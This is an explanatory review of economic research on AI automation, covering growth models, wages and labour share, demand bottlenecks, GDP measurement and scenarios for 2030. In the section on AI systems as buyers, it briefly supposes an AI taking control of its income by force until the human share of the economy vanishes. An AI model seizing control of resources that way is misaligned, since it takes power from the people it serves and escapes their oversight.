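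Bayesian Investor blames the slow growth almost entirely on σ, but that is hard to reconcile with the two simulations, which use the same σ. The post's main argument is stronger. It predicts general-purpose robots that match a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If that happens, even projections based on the computer industry's history are too slow, especially as the industry data end between 2017 and 2023. As evidence, Bayesian Investor cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. But those are computer tasks, and physical work has often taken longer to automate. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which still have not replaced most drivers more than 20 years after early successes in US government competitions.

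The fixed list of tasks is another weakness. Jones and Tonetti reply that new technology usually brings a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Their reply covers new methods but not tasks that firms drop altogether. If a company can redesign its product to avoid a slow step, that step was never essential. The historical measurement misses such cases because ChatGPT was asked only for tasks that existed both in 1950 and today.

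Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Those reasons also existed in the past, so the measured automation rate already partly reflects them, though AI could make such research more successful. The model also has only one kind of idea, so it cannot include the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. With that loop, AI might be able to do most cognitive work sooner, but the formula for infinite automation would still limit the gain until physical tasks were automated too.

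Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. These would behave like machines that are good at many tasks, so they would change the speed of automation more than the structure of the model. A more serious problem is that people and machines in the model never work together on the same task. If AI helps an electrician or a nurse do a task that still needs a person, people could improve by much more than 0.5 percent a year, and growth would not slow as much even if some tasks always needed them. Coey accepts that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

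Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly in areas like energy supply rather than human labour. In that case, σ would still limit growth but no longer protect wages.

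## Restrepo, Trammell and Korinek: an economy in which machines can do all work

Essential tasks that only people can do limit growth and support wages. Trammell and Korinek's review considers what happens when machines can do every task, including physical ones. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the same case with compute as the scarce input. In both, the labour share falls towards zero, but wages don't necessarily fall.

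### Machines that build machines

In the simplest version a machine can replace a person at any task, and output is

Y = vK + wL

where v is the yearly output of one unit of machinery and w is what one person produces, and therefore earns. Since output includes new machinery, v is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As in the all-machine economy described earlier, extra machines never run short of workers, so growth settles at the saving rate s times v, minus the wear rate δ:

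g = sv − δ

If a machine yields two thirds of its cost each year, the saving rate of 24 percent and the wear rate of 6 percent used earlier give growth of 0.24 × 2/3 − 0.06 = 10 percent a year. The table starts from today's labour share of about 60 percent.

| Year | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 18% |
| 20 | 9.7 | 1 | 6% |
| 30 | 27 | 1 | 2% |
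| 50 | 201 | 1 | 0.3% |

Growth starts at almost 14 percent, because savings from wages also buy machines, and slows to 10 percent as wages become a negligible share of income.

The income from machines must be enough to pay for more of them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation can cut the wages people save from, and so reduce the savings that pay for further automation. They use "breakaway" for the point where savings out of machine income alone can pay for further automation. The example is past that point from the start, because savings out of machine income each year equal 16 percent of the machine stock, and replacing worn-out machines takes only 6 percent.

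Trammell and Korinek also describe a mixed case, in which machines can build machines but consumer goods still require labour. If the machine stock grows by 10 percent a year and capital's exponent in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows by 3.3 percent a year and labour keeps two thirds of the income from making those goods. They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly 1. They add that the supply chains for robots and computers so far show little sign of this kind of growth.

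An economy can become fully automated without a breakthrough in robotics, provided a robot that can do any job is possible at some price. Suppose such a robot costs $1 million. As an economy accumulates ordinary equipment, wages rise and each additional piece of equipment adds less output. When capital's exponent is one third, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that firms start buying robots once they have $500,000 of equipment per worker. If equipment per worker is $200,000 today and grows by 2 percent a year, it would reach that level in 46 years, even if robots never became better or cheaper.

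### Why automating research alone does less

Suppose machines take over all research while people remain essential in production. Output per person then grows only as fast as ideas, at rate g. The stock of research machines grows in line with total output, at g + n, where n is population growth. For idea growth to hold steady, λ(g + n) must equal βg, so

g = λn / (β − λ)

If λ/β is one third and the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises annual growth from a third of a percent to half a percent. If the population is constant, growth still declines toward zero.

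The ratio λ/β could be higher for machines than for people. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew, and estimate the ratio at about three fifths after allowing for this. Copies of the best AI system would all be equally able. At three fifths, growth would be 1.5 percent a year, and it becomes explosive only when the ratio exceeds 1, as it may in software and chips. However, research may depend on information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. The pace of the rest of the economy would then limit how fast even millions of virtual researchers could make progress.

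Automated researchers could also invent the machines that automate production, so research might not stay the only automated sector for long.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo's two main assumptions are that AGI arrives, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of useful work, and that compute then grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" also covers inputs such as the energy machines use.

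Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount or value of that work also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both the amount and the value of that work stay bounded. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

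Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, even though the theory of comparative advantage suggests that people and AI should each specialise in what they do relatively well. If only people did one bottleneck task, growing compute would keep increasing the supply of everything else, while the number of people would limit the supply of that task. Its price would rise above the cost of the compute needed to do it, and firms would automate it. The price of supplementary work may never get that high, so firms may leave some of it to people.

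After that, a worker is worth the compute that he or she frees for other uses. If replacing one worker takes c units of compute, an economy with Q units of compute and L workers produces as much as one with Q + cL units of compute and nobody working. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling this total doubles output:

Y = v(Q + cL)

Here v is the output from one unit of compute. The wage is vc, and the labour share is cL/(Q + cL). As Q grows, the wage stays constant and the labour share approaches zero.

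Suppose, for example, that each unit of output takes one unit of routine work and one unit of difficult work. A person can do one unit of either a year. AI needs 4 units of compute for the routine work and 6 for the difficult work, so a unit of output takes 10 units of compute and v is one tenth. People specialise in the difficult work, where each saves 6 units of compute and so earns 0.6 units of output a year. The table shows the result for 100 workers.

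| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 600 | 120 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 5,400 | 600 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 59,400 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1% |

Wages end up a fifth higher than in the economy without AI. Restrepo proves that total wages can never end up lower than they would be without AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before. The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work, because firms would automate any work that cost more than the compute that could replace it.

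Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, object that today's workers are starting from an economy that is already partly automated. In the example, suppose AI learns the routine work first, while compute is plentiful. The difficult work then limits output to 100, and each of the 100 people doing it earns 1. When AI learns the difficult work too, their wage drops at once to 0.6, which is higher than the original 0.5 but 40 percent less than they were earning. Restrepo finds such sudden losses when progress in algorithms limits the pace of automation. When the supply of compute is the limit, total wages rise smoothly, although particular skills can lose value for a time.

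If AI also does the science, with λ equal to 1, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute. With β at 3 and compute growing by 20 percent a year, output grows by about 27 percent a year. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion. But he assumes a growth rate for compute that does not depend on output. If a constant share of output paid for new compute, as in the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth would explode.

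### When wages rise and when they fall

The wage stays constant in both examples because machines can replace people perfectly and only the number of machines grows. Trammell and Korinek show how other assumptions change the result. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, and capital has an exponent of one third in work that people do with equipment.

| Conditions | Wages |
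|---|---|
| Constant returns, σ above 1 but finite | Rise along with output |
| Constant returns, perfect substitutes | Rise only if technology makes people more productive |
| Robots and workers compete for the same capital | Fall if robots improve more than twice as fast as workers' technology |
| Natural resources earn 5% of income and only machines improve | Rise if σ is below 20, fall if it is above 20 |

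In the third case, owners can put their capital into robots or into equipment for workers to use. Better robots draw capital away from equipment. If robots become twice as productive and nothing else changes, wages fall by 29 percent. Restrepo's guarantee fails here because workers in a zone without AI would still have to match the higher return that robots now earn to get equipment. Restrepo accepts that the argument also fails if production needs scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with AI for them.

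Land and energy are the most likely such resources. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, argues that adding ever more AI workers would lower the value of each worker when other inputs can't keep up. This could happen, but wages would fall slowly if resources received 5 percent of income. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for people, a thousandfold rise in output from better machines would lower wages by only about 30 percent. Wages could fall much further if the resource share rose. Thompson and colleagues name rare-earth minerals as a possible bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will be a hard limit soon, because the resource share is not appreciably rising and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Scarce resources would also limit growth. With a 5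 percent resource share, technology that improves by 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent a year rather than accelerating growth.

These are long-run results, and wages can fall sooner if AI workers multiply before other capital catches up. In Edhan and Hellman's model, if the stock of ordinary capital is fixed and its exponent in the production function is one third, adding artificial labour reduces people's total income when the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is above 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, at present, further automation would raise average wages while reducing the labour share, although wages in some sectors could fall.

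### How quickly compute could replace people

Restrepo's result describes the labour share only in the limit, so it gives no date for the share's fall. In a discussion on the site empiricrafting, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin expect the labour share to fall a lot but think work with social or physical constraints will probably keep it above zero for centuries.

If AI could already do every job and nothing slowed the growth of compute, the labour share could fall to 1 percent in about 12 years. Trammell and Korinek's figure of 10 million virtual researchers on the Nvidia chips of early 2026 amounts to one for every 800 people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of AI compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, there would be one virtual worker for each person after seven years. In Restrepo's formula, the labour share would then be half, and it would reach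 1 percent within another five years. If matching a brain takes a thousand times more compute, the top of the range Restrepo uses, each date comes about seven years later.

Growth in the computing capacity added each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Thompson and colleagues note that most of the growth in compute for training language models came from higher spending, and that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent around 2000 to 8 percent by 2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If chips stopped improving, compute could grow only through saving and investment, at the rate sv − δ.

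Physical work could delay the transition further. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical tasks need far more compute than cognitive ones, which keeps the labour share up for decades before it reaches zero by year 100. But compute grows by 22 percent a year in that example. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the same total increase in compute would take 21 years.

### Work that needs a human by definition

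Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. The argument is plausible for services people buy for their results, but less so for sport, the counterexample that Thompson and colleagues give, because spectators value the human struggle itself.

Growth does not depend on who is right, because Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit if AI can do enough of the work, even if it can't do all of it. But the labour share does. If people spent a constant fraction of their rising incomes on things only humans can provide, the price of that work would rise without limit. That work would then be a bottleneck that firms could never automate, and Restrepo's first assumption rules out such bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending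 on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since engines replaced them, though both now do a much smaller share of transport. These models barely address demand, including how much buyers would want human-made services.

### Who owns the machines

Once the labour share is close to zero, the distribution of income depends almost entirely on who owns capital, which neither model includes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel estimate the effect using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would then rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on record, which is 0.63 for South Africa in 2014.

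It could rise further, because the assets that gain most from automation are more concentrated than wealth in general. The coefficient for publicly traded shares is above 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute little to building robots or chips. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though their shareholders are a much larger group.

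In the past, capital accumulation raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited inequality. Trammell argues that full automation removes this limit. Families who save more or earn higher returns would then grow richer relative to the rest indefinitely, unless governments taxed capital heavily. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive.

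Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, suggests providing a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI firms could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. In that case, workers might not even receive the value of the compute they save.

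## What an automated economy would make, and who would buy it

When most income goes to the owners of machines, what an economy makes depends on how those owners use their money. Workers spend most of their wages on food, housing and services. Owners save more, and their savings pay for chips, robots and buildings. The growth models described so far assume that someone will buy either kind of output. Moll and Imas list this among the assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, and they doubt that all of them will.

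### When consumers stop paying for innovation

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that automation could reduce the demand that makes further automation profitable. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that firms invest, so consumers buy a smaller share. AI firms may then earn too little from the next innovation to justify its cost.

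The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes an earlier version of the model. In that version, AI takes over a rising share of tasks, and workers and capital owners spend different fractions of their income. Firms pay for an innovation only if they expect its profits to cover the cost, which economists call a free-entry condition.

Two equations capture the mechanism in simplified form. Suppose workers spend all their wages and owners spend a fraction q of their income. If ℓ is the labour share, the share of output that goes to investment is

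I/Y = (1 − q)(1 − ℓ)

A labour share of 60 percent and the saving rate of 24 percent used earlier imply that q is 0.4. Free entry then requires

πM / (i + u) ≥ F, with M = C + (1 − φ)I

F is the cost of an innovation, π is the profit on each dollar of sales, i is the interest rate and u is the rate at which rivals or newer products end those profits. M, the market that rewards innovation, includes all consumer spending, C, but only part of investment spending, I. That part depends on how heavily profits rely on consumers (φ). The table assumes that F rises in line with output.

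| Labour share | Output consumed | Output invested | Reward for innovation if φ = 1 | If φ = 0.5 | If φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 24% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 45% | 67% | 33% | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 30% | 58% | 42% | 76 | 90 | 100 |
| 10% | 46% | 54% | 61 | 83 | 100 |

As the labour share drops to 10 percent, the reward relative to the cost falls by 39 percent if only consumer sales count, but does not fall if sales of machines and chips pay just as well.

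Lower interest rates make future profits more valuable, but the effect is small when products quickly become obsolete. If profits end at a rate of 20 percent a year, cutting the interest rate from 1 percent to zero raises their value by only 5 percent. Their value would have to rise by 65 percent to restore the reward in the last row with φ = 1.

The BIS simulates four outcomes. Under business as usual, output grows by 2 percent a year. A bounded productivity boost raises that rate by a constant amount, and transformative AI makes growth explosive. In the demand bottleneck, growth first rises, then drops below its historical trend as automation stalls. The labour share falls further than under business as usual or the bounded boost, but not towards zero, because firms stop automating before they have replaced all workers. Which outcome occurs depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers,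 how quickly competition erodes those profits and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete. The BIS calls all three factors uncertain, so the bottleneck is only a possibility.

### Could investment replace consumers?

A rising investment share does not in itself hold back growth. Owners buy machines now to consume more later. In the earlier all-machine economy, where a machine yields two thirds of its cost each year, investing 60 percent of output instead of 24 percent raises growth from 10 to 34 percent a year. Consumption starts 47 percent lower but overtakes consumption on the slower-growth path after about three years.

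Consumer markets can also keep growing while their share of output falls. Under the assumptions above, total consumption is qY + (1 − q)W, where W is total wages. With q at 0.4, consumption falls only if total wages drop by more than two thirds of the rise in output. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, highlights the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 but GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. Total wages are therefore almost unchanged, and with q at 0.4, consumption would be about 17 percent higher.

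A falling labour share is therefore not enough to create the bottleneck. Sales to other firms must also be a poor substitute for sales to consumers, and either innovation must become more expensive as the economy grows or wages must fall steeply.

That last condition does not describe the AI industry today. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study by BIS economists, reports that 55 percent of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Measured by value, almost half of the deals between AI firms also involved a supplier and its customer. But investors finance these deals in the hope that AI firms will later sell to customers outside this group. The study compares the boom with those in canals, railways and internet companies, where a real breakthrough attracted more capital than the eventual returns could justify.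 Demand from firms can replace consumer demand for years, but it is fragile if investors are counting on consumers to return.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the same loss of consumer demand but predicts too much automation rather than too little. Suppose ten equal firms share a market. Replacing a worker saves one firm $20,000 a year, but the worker's lost spending costs the ten firms $30,000 in profit between them, or $3,000 each. The firm that automates therefore gains $17,000. If all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. More competition strengthens the incentive to automate, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

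The two predictions are compatible because firms could overuse the AI they already have and underinvest in the next version. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the trap can persist in a model of the whole economy if adjustment is slow. The trap therefore matters less if other spending soon replaces the workers' lost spending. They propose a tax on automation. In this example, it would be $27,000 per replacement, which is the loss each replacement imposes on the other nine firms.

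In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, University of Chicago economist Alex Imas concludes that advanced AI probably cannot shrink the economy. Output falls in the models only under unrealistic conditions, though weak demand could still push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund as one remedy. The fund could hold shares in AI firms and pay the returns to households, giving them money to spend even if wages fell.

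### AI systems as buyers

The essay *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* argues that in an automated economy, AI's own consumption could displace human consumption and sustain long-term growth. Statisticians currently record AI's consumption as business investment or as intermediate goods (inputs used up in production).

One objection is that purchases between machines are not final demand. Suppose one company's AI buys $100 of data a day from a second company, whose AI buys $100 of computing from the first. Daily sales total $200 but add nothing to GDP, because each purchase is used up as an input and neither company makes a final product. If an AI orders a new factory, GDP does rise, but the factory belongs to shareholders who expect a return. On this view, AI agents make purchases on behalf of the owners, who are still the source of demand.

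The objection is weaker if AI systems decide how to use the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. Managers might give an AI control over its income because competition rewards firms that do, or the AI might take that control by force. In either case, the human share of the economy gradually vanishes.

Growth would not require anyone to consume. If AI-run firms reinvested all their output, the all-machine economy would grow by 61 percent a year, but people would get nothing from it, even though shareholders might still own the firms on paper. AI buyers could therefore make up for weak demand without making people better off.

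### What would stay scarce

As long as people control the spending, they will quickly have plenty of whatever machines make cheaply. More of their money should then go to things that remain scarce.

Land and other natural resources could become the bottleneck in an automated economy. Korinek notes in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the critical bottleneck before industrialisation, whereas labour was reproducible because populations could grow. Machines that can do all work would make labour reproducible again, and much faster than population growth did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* instead expects physical capital to replace human thinking as the bottleneck.

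The BIS already reports shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and the New York Fed (2026) finds that AI demand has raised the price of memory chips, and in turn of consumer electronics. These shortages are weak evidence of what will be scarce in the long run, because new factories and power stations can relieve them.

Some other goods are in fixed supply. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If the obstacle were beaches, a ban on renting them would let measured growth explode without making anyone better off.

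Human involvement may also stay scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on MIT FutureTech's site, Imas points out that before industrialisation, a shirt or a loaf of bread was hard to separate from the person who made it. Mass production separated the two, and AI could do the same for many services. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas predicted that a "relational sector" would remain, with goods and services valued partly because a person provided them.

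History supports the idea that spending shifts to other things once people have enough of something. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with fewer than 2 percent today. Workers and spending moved first into manufacturing and then into services. Trammell cites work by James Bessen showing that major categories of goods typically take a growing share of spending as they become abundant, then a shrinking share as buyers come close to having all they want.

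Baumol's cost disease explains part of this shift, and rising incomes explain another part, since richer people spend a larger share of their money on services even when prices stay the same. A summary of Imas's *What Will Be Scarce?* emphasises the effect of incomes. The distinction matters for forecasting because a preference for human service that strengthens with wealth could keep raising demand for it as machines made everyone richer. But the historical shift happened when only people could provide most services, so it does not show that buyers valued having a human provide them.

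JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* describes two experiments by Imas that address that question more directly. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that a random group could not buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that AI could easily make more.

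These results show that exclusivity raises prices and that AI's involvement can undermine that exclusivity, but not how much of their income people would spend on human work in a rich, automated economy. Sales of exclusive goods are also limited, because a larger supply makes the goods less exclusive, and exclusivity is part of what buyers are paying for.

The amount people spend on human work would determine total wages. If machines make everything else, the labour share equals the share of spending that goes to work only people can provide. Suppose the labour share is 60 percent today and output rises tenfold. Total wages stay the same if the share falls to 6 percent, rise by two thirds if it falls to 10 percent, and fall by five sixths if it falls to 1 percent.

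### Why abundance could slow measured growth

New goods also affect how fast the economy appears to grow. To measure real GDP, statisticians divide total spending by a price index, which tracks the prices of goods that people could buy in both of the years being compared. For example, a household might spend $100 a year, with AI tutoring becoming available in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
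|---|---|---|
| Food, at $1 a unit | 100 units | 80 units |
| AI tutoring, at $20 a course | not available | 1 course |
| Total spending | $100 | $100 |
| Price index | 100 | 100 |
| Real GDP | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the household would have paid up to $60 for the course. It is $40 better off, but measured growth is zero because the index has no earlier price to compare with the $20 price. Statisticians could correct this by asking people how much they value new products. GDP-B, a project run by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, already uses surveys to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up free software.

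Trammell agrees that a perfect survey would solve this problem but argues that a deeper one would remain. The growth rate of real GDP is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. A new good can therefore make everyone better off and still lower the average.

In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. If half of spending goes to quartets, GDP growth falls to 3 percent. After 20 years at that share, GDP is 1.8 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times if nobody had invented quartets. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too. Baumol's musicians also slowed growth, but their concerts existed from the start, whereas here the slowdown comes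 from an invention that people welcome.

This effect makes the outcome of full automation ambiguous. In the all-machine economy, growth depends mainly on how fast machines can copy themselves. Trammell notes that an octopus can produce 250,000 offspring a year and regards this as a lower bound for what robots could eventually do. At that rate, GDP would grow millions of times faster than it does today. But robots could also invent new goods much faster. Research would then have to cover more products, and each would start at a small scale, before producers had much chance to learn by doing.

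Trammell takes this furthest in a model where every good eventually becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. The enjoyment people get from any one good is limited, so they spend their money on goods that are still scarce. A good that will become free after i units of time, where i is less than 1, has a spending share of −4i ln i, and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i ln i). The product of the two is always 4, so every good contributes equally and GDP growth stays constant, even though output of each good explodes in turn.

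Trammell's median forecast is that GDP growth will peak at about ten times its present rate. If everything is automated, his middle 50 percent range for the peak is ten to a trillion times today's rate. A range this wide is hard to use for planning, but it reflects how little anyone knows about future preferences. The argument for slow growth depends on people tiring of more of the same. Buyers whose demand never levelled off, such as an AI-run firm that kept adding computing power, would keep spending on whatever grew fastest, and measured growth could explode.

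### What GDP leaves out

GDP also excludes most of what people do for themselves at home. It counts the work of cooking a meal in a restaurant but not in a family kitchen. AI could move a good deal of paid work into the home. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 because a free AI model prepares its tax return, it still gets the return and has $300 to spend on something else. But the work no longer counts towards GDP, which recovers only when the accountant finds other paid work.

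Household robots would create a larger gap. GDP includes the price of the robot in the year a family buys it but not the years of cleaning and cooking that follow. If a cleaning company owned the same robot and charged for each visit, GDP would include every visit. Trammell describes an expanded measure by Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura that adds home production to GDP. That measure would still omit better health and more leisure unless statisticians put a price on them too.

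In *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), Nobel laureate Michael Spence warns that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics. Trammell suggests choosing a measure to fit the question. Energy use, for example, could show how fast an economy is consuming natural resources, while an index based on interest rates and the value people place on their lives could show how well off they are.

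Unpaid AI work at home could also complicate the BIS argument. A family that gets tutoring, accounting and entertainment almost free spends less on them, which leaves less revenue to fund further innovation in those services. In that case, weak consumer spending could reflect abundance rather than falling living standards.

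## Scenarios for 2030 and the growth seen so far

Economists still state most of their forecasts in terms of GDP, although it misses much of what AI does for people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

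Korinek and colleagues built a model that represents such disagreements as different values for a few inputs. They published it in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, attributes it to the company's economics team. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the model describes, and one input comes from records of how people use its Claude models. Economists including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Ben Moll commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

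The model splits workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62 percent of US employment) and everyone else. AI affects only cognitive work, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is 0.5. The scenarios differ mainly in these inputs for 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
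| Share of paid work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group of occupations | 17% | 8% | 4% |

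Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of paid work that AI does or helps with, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The last row covers worker mobility. At 17 percent, the normal rate, a laid-off software engineer looking for work as an electrician has about a sixth of the chance that the same effort would give an electrician. The model then produces these results for the start of 2030:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
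|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

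Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Even in the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

Less than half of the extra output in the substantial scenario comes directly from higher productivity. TFP is 3 percent higher, and most of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 14 percent larger, since automated work needs chips and data centres. The results therefore depend on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent, which is half of a published long-run estimate. If supply rose by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI, rather than 32 percent higher, and average wages would be 9 percent lower, rather than 10 percent higher.

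How fast wages adjust matters just as much for cognitive workers. In the extreme scenario, their wages end up 42 percent lower than without AI if they adjust at once, but unemployment does not rise. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3 percent higher, but 24 percent of cognitive workers have no job. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and Anthropic lists this among the criticisms it has not yet answered.

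### Why research adds so little

Research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030 in all three scenarios. This effect is surprisingly small, given that automated research could make growth explosive in the earlier models.

The reason is that AI affects the production of ideas only by making GDP larger, since research receives a share of GDP that follows the same path with or without AI. Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and β to 2.86 in the idea production function. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is 32 percent larger by 2030. That raises the growth of ideas by at most 32 percent, from 1.67 to 2.2 percent a year, and only at the end of the period. By then the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If the budget stayed 32 percent larger forever, the stock would eventually be 1.32^(1/2.86) = 1.10 times as large.

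These numbers are small more because of the model's design than because of evidence about automated research. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI, so the feedback that Davidson and co-authors study cannot occur. The assumed inputs already include any gains from self-improving AI, which Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so leaving out this feedback is a serious problem for any forecast beyond 2030. Before then, faster AI research would matter mainly by moving the economy towards the inputs assumed in the extreme scenario.

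### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace or assist workers, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

Fifty-two percent of respondents expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expect it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40 percent think it will never make such a discovery. The median respondent expects AI to master six of the eight tasks, people to use it for 40 percent of the work it can do, and a displaced worker to take about eight months to find a new job.

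Korinek and colleagues estimated GDP by running each respondent's answers through the model, rather than asking respondents to forecast it. They used the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result is GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranges from 3 to 19 percent higher.

The match depends heavily on the list of tasks. By that measure, the median respondent expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work. People in cognitive occupations gave a median answer of 27 percent when asked about their own working hours. At that figure, AI could affect about 17 percent of all paid work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know how much of their work the eight tasks leave out.

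### One formula, very different answers

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1 percent in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with an estimate ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both papers use one formula, which also approximates the productivity gain in the Anthropic Institute's model:

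TFP gain ≈ E × D × G × ℓ

E is the share of work exposed to AI, D is the share of that work for which firms use AI, G is the cost saving on each task and ℓ is the labour share. The reasoning is that if a task accounts for 1 percent of all spending and its cost falls by a quarter, the economy can produce the same output for 0.25 percent less.

| | E | D | G | ℓ | TFP gain | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
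| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.66% | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 6.8% | 10 years |
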